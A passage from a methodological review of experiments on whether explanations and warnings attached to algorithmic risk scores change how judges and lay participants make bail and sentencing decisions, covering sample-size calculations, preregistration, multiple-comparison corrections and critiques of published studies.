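If fewer than one in five judges accept, as in the civil commitment study, recruiting 432 would take more than 2,100 invitations. A researcher who can recruit only half as many should probably keep the two arms that show the recommendation with and without the explanation, since that is the choice a court faces. She could test the filler on laypeople first, at much lower cost.

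Giving each judge five cases with the explanation and five without would require fewer judges, because each judge's general strictness cancels out. If the explanation affects everyone equally, about 62 judges in total could replace the 216 in those two arms. However, a judge who has read in one case that being under 30 adds four points will still know it in the next, where she is supposed to see the recommendation alone.

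Mixing can also distort an estimate of the tool's effect. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* models judges who pay more attention to a tool the more often they see it. Suppose a tool recommends custody 25 percentage points more often than judges would choose it. Judges who see the tool in every case follow it in 60 per cent of disagreements, and those who see it in half their cases follow it in 40 per cent. Regular use would then raise the custody rate by 0.6 × 25 = 15 percentage points, but an experiment that mixed cases would measure an increase of 0.4 × 25 = 10. If judges instead grow tired of frequent high-risk predictions, the experiment would overestimate the effect. The paper supports these possibilities with a model and simulations, not with new observations of judges, but they are a good reason to keep each judge in one arm.

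### Right advice and wrong advice

The calculation so far covers the average effect of an explanation, but the more important question is whether the explanation makes judges reject wrong advice without also making them reject right advice. Statisticians call this difference in effect an interaction. Measuring it requires four follow rates, for right and wrong advice in each of the two arms, and each rate is estimated from only part of the data. If every decision came from a different judge and half the advice were wrong, detecting an interaction of ten percentage points would take about 1,537 decisions per arm, four times as many as detecting an average effect of the same size.

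When each judge sees both right and wrong advice, her general readiness to follow the tool cancels out, which offsets much of the increase. With five right and five wrong recommendations per judge and a correlation of 0.2, the study needs 123 judges per arm, not many more than the 108 above. But planted errors have to be rare for judges to behave naturally. With three wrong recommendations in ten, the study needs 147 judges per arm, and with only one it needs 342. These figures assume that judges are equally good at telling right advice from wrong. If they are not, the study needs more judges.

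The interaction may also be smaller than ten points. If an explanation lowers the follow rate by ten points for wrong advice and by five points for right advice, the interaction is five points. Halving the effect quadruples the required sample, so even with five errors per judge she would need 492 judges in each arm.

### Fixing the plan in advance

Preregistration makes it harder for a researcher to pick whichever comparison favours explanations. Before collecting data, she posts a dated plan in a public archive, naming the main comparison, the main outcome, the number of judges, the reasons for excluding anyone and the method of analysis. The plan should include how the analysis will account for several decisions by the same judge. She can still explore the data afterwards, as long as she reports which analyses she had not planned.

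Online studies often include attention checks, simple questions that anyone who is reading will get right. Lin and colleagues analysed only the 71 per cent of participants who passed both of theirs. At that rate, a researcher would have to recruit 153 people to keep 108. Judges may do better, but they may also resent trick questions, so a check could simply ask what the defendant was convicted of. It should come before judges see anything that differs between arms, to avoid the uneven exclusions in the study by McPhee and colleagues.

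Even with only four planned outcomes, if there are no real effects and the tests are independent, testing each at the 5 per cent level gives a 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 per cent, chance of at least one false positive. A researcher who needs more than one main outcome can use Holm's correction, which ranks the p-values from smallest to largest. With four tests, the smallest must be below 0.05/4, the next below 0.05/3, and so on, and the researcher stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold.

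Green and Chen compared four arms with an arm that saw only the score. The arm with feedback did worse, with a p-value below one in a million, which easily passes Holm's correction for multiple comparisons. The arm that answered twice did better, but its p-value of 0.041 is above Holm's threshold of 0.017. In a parallel experiment on loans, the same comparison gave a p-value of 0.019, which narrowly misses the threshold. Two results in the same direction make chance a less likely explanation, but each is weaker evidence than its uncorrected p-value suggests.

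### Reporting that nothing changed

A result that is not statistically significant may mean that the explanation does nothing, or that the study was too small to tell. A confidence interval helps to separate these. Say judges are right 50 per cent of the time with the recommendation alone and 52 per cent with the explanation. With 108 judges per arm and ten cases each, the standard error of the difference is

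$$\sqrt{\frac{2.8 \times (0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.52 \times 0.48)}{1080}} \approx 0.036$$

The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the two-point difference, from about −5 to +9 points. The interval excludes a rise of ten points, but not a rise of five or a small harm. With 20 judges per arm, the same percentages would give an interval from −14 to +18 points, which excludes very little.

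*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) reports its null results in unusual detail. The readers in its experiments were two language models, not people, so the method carries over to judges but the findings do not. In one task, the models estimated how far off a forecast of household electricity use was. They were right 41.7 per cent of the time with a feature attribution and accuracy figures, and 39.2 per cent when they also had a written explanation. The explanation multiplied the odds of a right answer by an estimated 0.83, with an interval from 0.47 to 1.48. Given the 41.7 per cent baseline, that interval corresponds to an accuracy of roughly 25 to 51 per cent with the explanation.

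Lukassen and colleagues also treated effects within about five points of zero as too small to matter, and would call an effect practically zero only if 95 per cent of the probability fell within that range. When they compared the fullest version of the materials with the barest, only 35 per cent did. The paper concludes that explanations did not improve accuracy in any of its five tasks. For this task at least, that conclusion describes what the researchers observed and does not show that explanations have no effect.

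Researchers studying judges should set such a range in the preregistered plan, after asking court officials how large an improvement would justify the cost of adding explanations. If officials say five points, the interval has to be narrow enough to exclude five, which would take about 216 judges per arm even if the two arms came out exactly equal.

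## Simulated-case experiments with lay participants

An explanation can improve how people use a risk score only if they pay attention to the score. Two experiments from 2019 measured how much attention online workers pay to a score shown without an explanation, with quite different results.

In the pretrial experiment where Green and Chen introduced the influence score, workers who saw the tool's prediction moved about 61 per cent of the way from the average unaided prediction to the tool's. They also predicted better, scoring 0.786 on average, compared with 0.756 without the tool.

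Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019), in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, asked participants for a yes-or-no prediction instead of a percentage. The 103 participants, about three quarters of whom had served on a jury, read 50 past cases from Broward County, Florida, and predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. They then saw a tool's prediction, with a note that the tool was right 68 per cent of the time, and could revise their answer. They changed only 390 of 5,150 predictions, and their accuracy rose from 60.2 to 61.6 per cent.

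Much of the difference comes from how the researchers measured influence. Participants in the second experiment already agreed with the tool in 3,692 predictions. In the other 1,458, they adopted its advice 340 times, or 23 per cent. A yes-or-no answer also doesn't capture smaller changes, since someone who lowers her estimate from 80 to 60 per cent still answers yes. These participants had also committed to a prediction before they saw the advice.

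Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that participants changed 8.45 per cent of their predictions after advice that a defendant would not reoffend and 5.7 per cent after the opposite advice. They conclude that people respond more to the first kind of advice, but their published counts suggest that participants had more occasions to change their predictions in that direction. Participants predicted reoffending more often than the tool did, so they disagreed with it 1,149 times when it predicted no new crime and only 309 times when it predicted one. After the advice, those disagreements fell to 939 and 229, or by 18 and 26 per cent. If anything, participants who disagreed with the tool were slightly more willing to change their predictions when it predicted reoffending.

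### Adding an explanation to the score

Ibrahim and colleagues (2023) tested four explanations at once: two feature attributions and two sets of counterfactuals. Each of their 559 participants rated, from 0 to 10, how likely each of 30 defendants was to commit another crime before trial. The tool used six facts, such as age, earlier convictions and type of offence, and its AUC was 0.68.

The full feature attribution ranked the facts by importance. Each counterfactual explanation showed three altered profiles that would have moved the defendant across the line between scores of 5 and 6, where the tool's high-risk category began. In the limited version, the software could alter only age, earlier convictions and whether the charge was a felony.

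The counterfactuals brought no significant gain over the score alone, perhaps partly because of how the software chose them. It generated varied examples at random, without looking for the smallest change to the record. One participant started ignoring them because they showed "really high numbers of other convictions" and extreme differences in age. Another objected that they showed how the algorithm could have decided differently, but not why it decided as it did. The result is therefore weaker evidence about explanations like the warehouse thief's, which changes one conviction.

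A few participants did use the explanations. One usually lowered the risk rating when a defendant was close to the age at which the tool would have given a lower score, which is a sensible way to soften an abrupt cutoff. Another noticed that the tool would have given a defendant a lower score with more juvenile charges, and concluded that it was "off base".

Ibrahim and colleagues also looked separately at cases where the tool's score was wrong. In these cases, participants who saw counterfactuals that could change any fact did significantly better than those who saw the score alone. No other explanation had this effect. These participants may have engaged with the explanation, but they would also have done better if they had simply given every score a little less weight.

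Suppose a tool puts a defendant's risk of reoffending at 80 per cent and a participant lowers it to 70. If he does not reoffend, her prediction score rises from 0.36 to 0.51. If he does, it falls from 0.96 to 0.91. If three in four such defendants reoffend, the gains and losses cancel out exactly, yet she scores higher on the cases the tool got wrong without having identified any of them. Participants in this arm were no more accurate overall than those who saw the score alone, which is consistent with this explanation. The finding is also one of four comparisons tested at the 5 per cent level, so it could be due to chance.

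Two of the explanations may have improved people's judgement of the tool's accuracy or fairness. Among people who saw varied counterfactuals, those the tool influenced more also thought they should be more accountable if a decision went wrong. But none of this led to better predictions. One likely reason is that a general opinion of a tool is hard to apply to a particular case. Someone who correctly concludes that a tool is right seven times in ten still doesn't know which scores to reject.

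The evidence on whether people rely more on better predictions is contradictory. They did in every arm of the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues. In the larger of Green and Chen's two 2019 experiments, five arms used a prediction tool for bail cases, and in three of them people relied on the tool less when its prediction was better.

The two analyses differ in ways that might account for this. Ibrahim and colleagues compared participants with one another and left out the 17 per cent who moved away from the tool's score or beyond it, while Green and Chen compared individual predictions. Neither result favours explanations, because in both experiments participants who saw only the score showed the same pattern as those who also saw an explanation. The one exception, and the only positive result in ten tests, came from Green and Chen's parallel experiment on loans, where only participants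 given an explanation relied more on better predictions.

### Race and the response to a score

In their first experiment, Green and Chen found that a tool can affect Black and white defendants differently even when everyone sees its predictions in the same form. When the tool predicted a higher risk than people did without it, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants (95 per cent interval for the difference, 0.02 to 0.25). When it predicted a lower risk, its influence was almost the same for both groups.

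The tool raised estimates by an average of 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants, a small gap of 1.2 points. The gap was not significant when Green and Chen averaged the predictions for each defendant (p = 0.076), but it was when they counted every prediction separately (p = 0.003). The second test probably overstates the certainty, because each participant made 25 predictions.

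Participants gave a higher figure than the tool in 30 per cent of predictions about Black defendants and 22 per cent of those about white defendants. Race was not significantly associated with these departures once the researchers controlled for age, offence and criminal record. Black defendants in the sample had more prior arrests and convictions on average, so participants' double counting of criminal records affected them more.

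Partly to discourage double counting, Green and Chen included an arm in their second experiment that showed participants which facts had notably raised or lowered the prediction. These participants still adjusted upwards from the score more for Black defendants than for white ones, a highly significant gap. The gap was 2.3 percentage points for participants who saw the score alone, 4.1 for those who also learned the outcome after each case, and 0.6 for those who answered once before seeing the score and again afterwards.

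The influence figures do not show that the explanation narrowed the racial gap in the tool's influence, although they seem more favorable to explanations. When the tool predicted a higher risk than unaided participants did, its influence in the score-only arm was 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for white defendants, a significant difference. In the explanation arm, the difference was in the same direction but was not significant. Green and Chen did not compare the two arms directly, which would have been necessary to show that the gap narrowed.

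The difference in influence of just 0.07 in the arm that answered twice has a similar limitation. The researchers measured influence there from each participant's own first answer, which may already have contained a racial difference. The 0.6-point gap in departures does not have this problem, and it suggests that asking people to think about the case first reduces the disparity more than explaining the score does.

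In the later experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, participants lowered the tool's scores more for Black defendants, reversing the earlier result. Even the widest gap, which occurred with varied counterfactuals, was equivalent to only about six percentage points. The tool's influence did not differ significantly by race. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people had become more aware of racial bias in algorithms, but the reversal may also have occurred because the two teams used different tools and defendants. Racial effects from a sample recruited in 2018 may not hold for people deciding today, so a study of judges would have to measure them again.

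### Testing the court's warnings

An early experiment tested one of the five warnings that the Wisconsin Supreme Court requires alongside COMPAS scores, the caution that the tool may disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk. The researchers divided 225 online workers in the United States into three groups of 75 and showed everyone the same 40 defendants from Broward County.

Workers correctly predicted reoffending in 54.2 per cent of cases from the profile alone, 51.0 per cent with the COMPAS score added, and 53.5 per cent with the score and the caution. None of the differences the researchers tested was statistically significant. The p-value for adding the caution, 0.149, implies a 95 per cent interval from about −1 to +6 percentage points, so the caution may have had no effect or may have raised accuracy by several points. When asked how they had used the scores, participants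 did not mention the caution.

In a follow-up with the same defendants, the researchers lowered the COMPAS scores by up to three points for one group and raised them by up to three for another. Participants' own ratings averaged 3.88 with the lowered scores and 5.96 with the raised ones, so people readily followed false scores. Neither group saw a warning, so the follow-up doesn't show whether one would have reduced this effect. Adding two groups that saw the court's warnings would have tested this directly.

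*Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* (Engel and Grgić-Hlača, 2021) reports a much larger study of the court's warnings. The study recruited 878 people in the United States with jury experience and used 50 past cases with known outcomes. The warnings changed participants' confidence and their estimates of how likely defendants were to reoffend. They did not change bail decisions or make participants better at identifying who reoffended within two years.

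Engel and Grgić-Hlača then varied the experiment. Results were essentially the same when the warnings used plain language instead of the court's legal wording, which might have put people off, and when participants were told how inaccurate the tool's predictions were. The warnings also did not affect bail decisions among participants who saw the prediction from the start, and so had no earlier decision they might be reluctant to change. Including more defendants who had committed violent crimes made no difference.

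A participant's risk estimate can change without changing her bail decision, because bail in these experiments is a yes-or-no choice. If she detains anyone whose risk she puts above 50 per cent, she will still detain a defendant after a warning lowers her estimate from 70 to 60 per cent. A judge choosing a sentence between 12 and 18 months has no single cutoff, so the same change in her estimate might shorten the sentence. The null result for bail is therefore weaker evidence about sentence length than about the choice between prison and probation.

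Stronger measures did change participants' behaviour, but for the worse. When Engel and Grgić-Hlača gave participants feedback and paid them for correct answers, the warnings had a small effect of borderline significance. When they also made the warnings graphically striking, participants followed the advice less, and the effect was clearly significant. But participants mostly rejected the advice when it was closer to the truth, so a court that looked only at how often people overrode the tool would have wrongly concluded that the warnings worked.

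The court's approach also depends on people telling good scores from bad ones. In Green and Chen's second experiment, no group of participants could accurately judge how well the tool performed. Among those who answered twice, people who had seen the tool perform better rated it less accurate. A general warning gives such people a reason to distrust the tool but does not help them decide when to distrust it.

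Incentives may matter more than wording. In another part of their 2019 work, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues paid some participants for correct predictions and others for avoiding a particular kind of error, but neither payment made them more responsive to the advice. Paying people to follow the advice did. Each group had only 20 members, so the two null results are not very informative, but the positive result suggests that judges may respond to what their court rewards. For example, a judge who has to justify every override in writing has a reason to follow the tool, even if it comes with a warning.

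### Judging whether the tool is fair

Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, tested instead whether explanations help people notice that a tool is unfair. They showed each of 160 online workers six cases from the Broward County records. For each case, participants first predicted whether the defendant would reoffend. Then they saw the software's prediction with an explanation, and rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the software had made the prediction fairly.

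The explanations came in four styles. Two described the software or its data in general, by listing the weight of every factor or the reoffending rates of people with each characteristic. The other two explained the prediction for the particular defendant, either with a counterfactual or by giving the share of matching past defendants who had the predicted outcome.

The researchers deliberately showed half the participants an unfair model. It was trained on the original data and counted being African American towards a higher risk. The other participants saw a model trained on data that the researchers had adjusted to remove most of this effect. In two of each person's six cases, the original model would have made the opposite prediction if the defendant's recorded race had been different.

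Participants rated the adjusted model as fairer and the cases in which the prediction depended on race as less fair. Explanations about the particular defendant revealed this difference between cases better than general ones did, and the clearest contrast was between the counterfactual and the list of weights (p = 0.02). However, the cases that depended on race were all very close calls, with the original model's confidence averaging only 52 per cent. An explanation that showed how close the call was could therefore have lowered the fairness rating even among people who did not consider race.

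Telling participants that a white defendant would have received the milder prediction lowered fairness ratings mainly among people who already thought it wrong to use race. A third of participants considered using race fair or were neutral, so this counterfactual explanation revealed nothing they objected to. Dodge and colleagues found this pattern only after adding participants' earlier opinions to the analysis and trying several versions of the analysis. Each combination of model and explanation had 20 people, so the result needs replication.

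The finding also has limited use in court, because designers normally leave race out of risk tools. A counterfactual explanation of such a tool cannot show that a different race would have changed the score. It can only cite facts such as earlier arrests, which may reflect biased policing without looking unfair. Participants also made no second prediction after reading the explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether noticing unfairness would have changed a decision.

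### How large a benefit the experiments could have missed

| Experiment | Participants per arm | Added information | Predictions or decisions | Estimates and opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues | About 93 on average | Four explanations | No significant gain in accuracy over the score alone | Better judgement of the tool's accuracy or fairness in two arms |
| Green and Chen, second experiment | 174 with an explanation | Facts that raised or lowered the score | No significant gain in accuracy over the score alone | No better judgement of the tool's accuracy |
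| Engel and Grgić-Hlača | 878 in total | The court's warnings | Bail decisions unchanged | Risk estimates and confidence changed |
| Dodge and colleagues | 20 | Four explanations, with no unexplained arm | Not measured after the explanation | Fairness ratings varied with the case and explanation |

In these experiments, adding these explanations or warnings to a score did not make lay participants measurably better at predicting who would reoffend, though it sometimes changed how they saw the tool. An experiment with imprecise estimates could have missed a modest benefit.

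A rough calculation suggests that the explanation in Green and Chen's second experiment could have improved predictions by up to two thirds as much as the score itself did, even though adding it to the score made no significant difference. They found a difference of 0.008 between two arms of about 190 people, with a p-value of 0.041, which implies a standard error of about 0.004. The explanation arm was only slightly smaller and probably had similar precision. A non-significant difference from the score alone would therefore be at most about 0.008, and the top of its 95 per cent interval at most about 0.016, compared with the 0.024 improvement from the score. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the published effect size suggests that the test treated each participant's 40 predictions as independent.

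The best estimate is much lower than that upper limit. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, no group given an explanation scored higher than the group given the score alone. These formats now seem unlikely to help much with this kind of task, though a small benefit remains possible.

The experiments are not fully independent, because several used the same Florida records, which the news organisation ProPublica published in 2016. These include the experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues, Dodge and colleagues, and Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, as well as the early test of the caution. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) also used these records, but it varied the number of AI advisers and how human they seemed, not the explanation. If something about the records makes explanations unhelpful, such as having only a handful of facts to explain, repeating the experiment with the same defendants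 will not reveal it.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested explanations written by large language models on two prediction tasks unrelated to crime. People followed the AI significantly more often when its prediction came with a neutral explanation than when they saw the prediction alone, but the kind of explanation had no significant effect on accuracy. The most persuasive versions did not increase reliance further. A fluent rationale for a sentencing recommendation could also lead judges to follow it more often, and measuring accuracy alone would not reveal this.

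Participants in these experiments never had to pass a sentence. The Pennsylvania data that Berger and colleagues reanalysed described people who had already been sentenced, but even there participants only predicted rearrest.

### Paid workers in place of judges

Online workers differ from judges in several ways, any of which could change how they respond to a risk score. They have no legal training, have never had to account for a decision in open court, and have no responsibility for what happens to the defendant. They read a few lines about each defendant instead of a file. Ibrahim and colleagues paid workers $2.40 for 30 predictions and two surveys, which gives them little reason to study an explanation closely.

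Grgić-Hlača and colleagues defend the use of laypeople on principle. Judges differ in their experience with risk tools, the cases they usually hear and their courts' attitudes to jail, and the researchers worry that these differences would confuse the results. They argue that differences among laypeople are more likely to even out across the arms of the experiment. But random assignment also evens out differences among judges if enough judges take part. Courts also need to know how the tools work with judges' experience included, so an experiment that removes it gains precision but doesn't answer their question.

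The better argument for online workers is that researchers can recruit them in large numbers. Ibrahim and colleagues still had 559 participants after excluding 179 for failed attention checks or poor answers, and few studies of judges could lose that many. But these experiments have not made full use of this advantage, because researchers spread their participants over many arms. With 559 people, Ibrahim and colleagues could have put about 280 in each of two arms and compared one explanation with the score alone far more precisely.

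Large samples reduce random error, but they don't correct for differences between online workers and judges, which could bias the results in either direction. Judges know more about crime and sentencing, so they may spot a flaw that an explanation reveals and a layperson misses, in which case the lay experiments would underestimate the benefit of explanations. Judges also have more settled views and less need of a tool's estimate, so they may ignore an explanation that laypeople at least read. Results from online workers are therefore a poor basis for concluding either that judges cannot benefit from explanations or that courts should introduce them.

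Lay experiments are useful for choosing what to test on judges. Researchers can cheaply discover that people find a random counterfactual absurd, or that a graphical warning makes them reject good advice, and drop both before involving judges. They can also compare several wordings of the same explanation, which would waste judges' time.

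## Simulated-case experiments with judges and other legal professionals

Judges are much harder to recruit than online workers. A researcher can hand out the cases at a judicial conference, where most of the audience will probably take part, but judges who come to a session on AI may have unusually strong views about it. A compulsory training course also reaches judges who would never volunteer, but they should decide the cases before the course teaches them about risk tools. A court administration can invite every judge in its area or a random sample. Judges may then worry that the administration will see their answers, so the researcher should promise that it won't.

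Email is the cheapest way to recruit judges, but it often brings few replies. Jonnson and Viljoen (2020), in *What are Judges' Views of Risk Assessments*, invited 2,450 members of two American judges' associations to a study that took 15 to 20 minutes, and only 9.2 per cent responded. After the researchers removed people who answered few or no questions, 170 judges remained, 64 of them from Michigan. Of those 170, 31 failed a check on what they had read, which left 139 for the experiment, or fewer than 6 per cent of those invited.

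Jonnson and Viljoen recommend recruiting by post, because earlier postal surveys of judges had response rates of 25 and 53 per cent. The survey with the 53 per cent rate was about a tool used in Virginia, so familiarity with the subject may have helped as much as the use of post. Researchers cannot always pay participants. McPhee and colleagues, who recruited juvenile court staff through professional email lists, paid nobody because states and courts had different rules about paying their employees for research.

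### What low response rates do to the results

A low response rate can make a survey's main figure almost meaningless. torre.news' *US federal judges increasingly turn to AI* (2026) reports that 112 of a random sample of 502 US federal judges answered a Northwestern University survey, and that 60 per cent of them used at least one AI tool in their work. The true figure for the sample could be anywhere from 13 per cent, if none of the other 390 judges used AI, to 91 per cent, if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but judges who use AI may well be keener to answer questions about it.

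Experiments are less vulnerable to low participation, because random assignment keeps the arms comparable even when few judges take part. But explanations may affect the judges who declined differently. Suppose an explanation raises correct decisions by ten percentage points among the 20 per cent of judges who are curious about risk tools, and does nothing for the rest. Its average effect on all judges is two points. If 30 per cent of the curious judges and 5 per cent of the others take part, curious judges make up 60 per cent of participants, and the experiment will show an effect of about six points.

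A researcher can ask the court administration for the age, experience and court type of all the judges she invited, and compare these with the same details for those who took part to see whether the participants are typical. She can also compare early replies with those that came only after a reminder, since late repliers may be more like the judges who never replied.

### Deciding on paper

Even a judge who takes the study seriously is deciding under different conditions than in court. She has no defendant before her and no lawyers to question, and nobody will appeal. She reads a page or two instead of a file, so a single line about a risk score stands out more than in a full pre-sentence report. She also knows that researchers will study her answer, so she may choose the sentence that looks fairest.

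Some of these problems have partial remedies. If each judge sees only one version of a case, she cannot tell that the researcher has varied the defendant's race or income, so she has less reason to guard against appearing biased. The order of the questions also matters. Jonnson and Viljoen asked judges for their opinions of risk tools before showing them a case, and the version without a tool did not state that none had been used. They acknowledge that judges may have assumed there was one anyway, which would have hidden some of its effect. Researchers can avoid this by asking for opinions at the end.

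### A score that worked against the poor defendant

In *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants*, Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020) randomly assigned 340 judges with sentencing experience to one of four vignettes about a man convicted of a drug offence. In two of them he was relatively poor, a casual construction labourer who had dropped out of high school. In the other two he was a computer technician with a degree. Only one vignette in each pair included risk assessment information. Judges chose between probation, jail and prison.

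The risk information was the same for both men and put them at medium risk. Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice*, which quotes the study at length, gives the share of judges who chose jail or prison:

| | Relatively poor defendant | Relatively affluent defendant | Poor minus affluent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No risk information | 45.8% | 59.5% | −13.7 points |
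| Risk information | 61.2% | 44.4% | +16.8 points |
| Change | +15.4 points | −15.1 points | +30.5 points |

Judges were more lenient towards the poor man than the other defendant when they had no risk information, but harsher on him when they did. The interaction between risk information and social class was 30.5 percentage points. Averaged over both defendants, the risk information raised the incarceration rate by less than 0.2 percentage points, so a researcher who used only one description, or ignored social class in the analysis, could easily have missed the interaction.

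Skeem and colleagues suggest that poverty can make a defendant seem both less to blame for the crime and more likely to reoffend. A risk score may draw the judge's attention to the risk of reoffending. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after finding an interaction they had tentatively not expected. The size of the effect is also uncertain. If each of the four groups had 85 judges, a rough 95 per cent interval for the interaction runs from about 10 to 51 points. The result held when the researchers controlled for the judges' sex, race, politics and jurisdiction.

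The researchers warn that they may have overestimated the effect. They deliberately wrote a case in which either probation or incarceration was a reasonable sentence, and chose an offence that people associate with poverty. A judge who had less discretion, or who saw the defendant in person, might respond less to his social class.

The experiment shows an effect of risk information but does not measure the effect of explanations, because judges received either all of the information or none of it.

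The finding is still a reason to test explanations on judges. The line "In work: −2" in the warehouse thief's feature attribution might stop a judge from counting his job twice, but it also reminds her that people without jobs score higher. An explanation could therefore narrow or widen the gap between rich and poor defendants.

### Separating the rating from the risk factors

Jonnson and Viljoen came closer to testing an explanation. Their judges read about a teenage boy who had pleaded guilty to a minor theft. In half the vignettes he had many risk factors, such as truancy and drug use, and in the other half he had few, along with a steady job and strong family ties. Half of each kind also included a rating of high or low risk from an "empirically supported" tool, so that the researchers could separate the effect of the rating from the effect of the facts behind it.

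The facts of the case mattered far more than the rating. On a scale from 0 to 5, judges' agreement that the boy would be a lifelong criminal averaged 2.47 when he had many risk factors and 0.53 when he had few. Adding the rating did not significantly change their impressions of him or their decisions about where to place him. For the boy with many risk factors, 56 per cent of judges recommended a group home or custody when they saw the rating, and 49 per cent when they did not.

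These figures do not contradict the study by Skeem and colleagues, because the groups were small. By a rough calculation, the seven-point difference has an interval from about −17 to +32 points, which includes the 15-point changes in Skeem and colleagues' experiment. Jonnson and Viljoen also did not vary the boy's social class independently of his risk.

The rating had a clearer effect on treatment. With it, 24 of 25 judges (96 per cent) recommended an intensive programme for the high-risk boy, compared with 33 of 42 (79 per cent) without it, and their recommendations varied less. With so few judges, a few different answers would have changed the result. The test of whether the rating's effect depended on the boy's risk narrowly missed significance (p = 0.062). With the rating, 24 judges recommended an intensive programme for each one who did not, but the paper presents this as judges being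 24 times more likely to recommend such programmes when a tool was present.

The rating always agreed with the description, so judges could work out the boy's risk for themselves, as the researchers point out. An explanation adds little in such a case. It is more useful when the score is surprising, for example when a boy with a job and a supportive family is rated as high risk.

### Advice from an algorithm or from a person

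Studies of legal professionals often include very few judges. *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms* (Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues, 2025) reports a late-2022 survey of 1,019 Americans with experience in law or law enforcement. About 42 per cent were lawyers or law students, 31 per cent had worked as paralegals and 29 per cent in law enforcement, with some overlap. Only 2.8 per cent, or about 29 people, were judges.

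In the first of three experiments, participants read eight short profiles from the Broward County records and estimated how likely each defendant was to commit another felony within two years. They then saw somebody else's estimate and could revise their own. The researchers randomly varied whether this advice came from a survey of 286 people like the participant, a judge with more than ten years' experience, or an algorithm. The number was the same in each case. They measured how far people moved with the weight of advice:

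$$\text{Weight of advice} = \frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|a - u_1|}$$

Here u₁ is the first estimate, u₂ is the revised estimate and a is the advice. This measure resembles the influence score, but it uses the person's own first estimate as the baseline and ignores the direction of the change. Someone who starts at 40 per cent and sees advice of 60 per cent gets a weight of 0.25 whether she moves to 45 or to 35, so the researchers also measured how far the final estimate was from the advice.

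Most participants moved less than halfway towards the advice, with 79 per cent giving it a weight below 0.5. Participants gave the algorithm's advice about 6 per cent more weight than the experienced judge's, and the judge's about 12 per cent more than the survey's. On the other measure, final estimates were about one point closer to the algorithm's advice than to the judge's, but this difference was not significant. The preference for the algorithm over the judge is therefore small and depends on the measure, while the preference for either over the survey is much clearer.

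The wording may have contributed, because participants were told that the algorithm drew on "thousands of past defendant records", which sounds authoritative. This description was the same for every defendant, so it did not explain any particular estimate. The experiment also had no group without advice, so some of the movement may have come from giving people a second chance to answer.

In the third experiment, participants sentenced a first-time offender who had pleaded guilty to conspiring to transport cocaine. The guidelines suggested 5 to 15 years, but an adviser called him low risk and recommended two years. Participants chose sentences closer to this recommendation when the adviser was a probation officer or a prosecutor than when it was a judge or an algorithm. The prosecutor's advice may have been more convincing partly because prosecutors don't usually ask for leniency. Kennedy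 and colleagues also suggest that people may accept an algorithm's forecast more readily than the punishment it recommends. If so, an explanation that works for a risk score might fail for a recommended sentence.

Participants' comments about the algorithm were a poor guide to how they used it. One did not trust it because they had "no idea what it's calculating", yet gave it slightly more weight than other advice. Another called algorithms unreliable for predicting human behaviour, then changed every estimate to match the algorithm's. A judge's complaint that a tool is opaque is therefore weak evidence that she ignores it, or that explaining it would change her decisions.

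The researchers found no significant differences between the professions, but they left judges out of that analysis because there were too few of them. An earlier experiment with a national sample of the public found the same 6 per cent preference for the algorithm over the judge. This is some evidence that results from lay participants carry over to lawyers and police officers, but it is still unknown whether they carry over to judges.

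### When reasons reveal new facts

In Belgium and the Netherlands, a court may read a defendant's risk assessment before deciding whether he is guilty. In *Justice at Risk?*, De Beuf, van Es and colleagues (2025) tested whether this affects the verdict. They ran three experiments, none with judges as participants. The first had 368 law and criminology students in Belgium, the second had 236 students in the Netherlands, nearly all in criminology, and the third had 75 Belgians eligible for jury service.

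All participants read about a man who denied committing a serious assault, and the evidence was deliberately inconclusive. One group received no information about his risk, while the others read that an assessor using a 20-factor instrument had rated it as low or high. In the first experiment, the report described the factors only in general terms, and the low-risk and high-risk versions differed only in the final rating. In the two later experiments, the report named the defendant's own risk factors. In the high-risk version, he had dropped out of training, had no job and smoked marijuana, while in the low-risk version he had finished school and worked in construction.

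In the first experiment, 79 per cent of participants convicted the high-risk man, 70 per cent the low-risk man and 73 per cent the man with no rating. These differences were not statistically significant, although the true gap between high and low risk could be as large as about 20 points. Participants rated the low-risk man's claim of innocence as more credible, at an average of 4.2 out of 10, compared with 3.3 for the high-risk man and 3.5 for the man with no rating. The later experiments found no effect on verdicts or on how people judged the evidence.

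Comparing the first experiment with the later ones can't show whether personal reasons make a difference, because the experiments also differed in other ways. The second experiment had participants from a different country and mostly from a different subject, and the report came from the probation service instead of an expert witness. Participants in the later experiments decided whether the man should be convicted, not whether he was guilty, and weren't asked about credibility, the only measure on which the first experiment had found an effect. Any of these changes could have hidden or produced a difference. De Beuf and colleagues could have isolated the effect of the format by randomly assigning participants in a single experiment to the general or the personal report.

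Even then, the personal report would have done more than explain the rating, because it gave participants information about the defendant that the general report left out. A reader might react to the marijuana itself, whether or not it had affected the rating. The low-risk version also described him as a calm young man and said the assessor found it hard to understand "why he went mad like that". This wording implies that he committed the assault, and that suggestion of guilt could have cancelled out any benefit of the low rating.

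### Recent studies of advice with reasons

Dhungel and Heine, who interviewed 20 German judges about AI for *Cui bono?*, report that few studies involve judges directly. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, whose review mainly covers English-language research from 2010 to 2025, also found substantial gaps in what is known about how judges respond to AI advice. Two studies from 2026 show how researchers design experiments on advice that comes with reasons, although neither settles how judges respond to those reasons.

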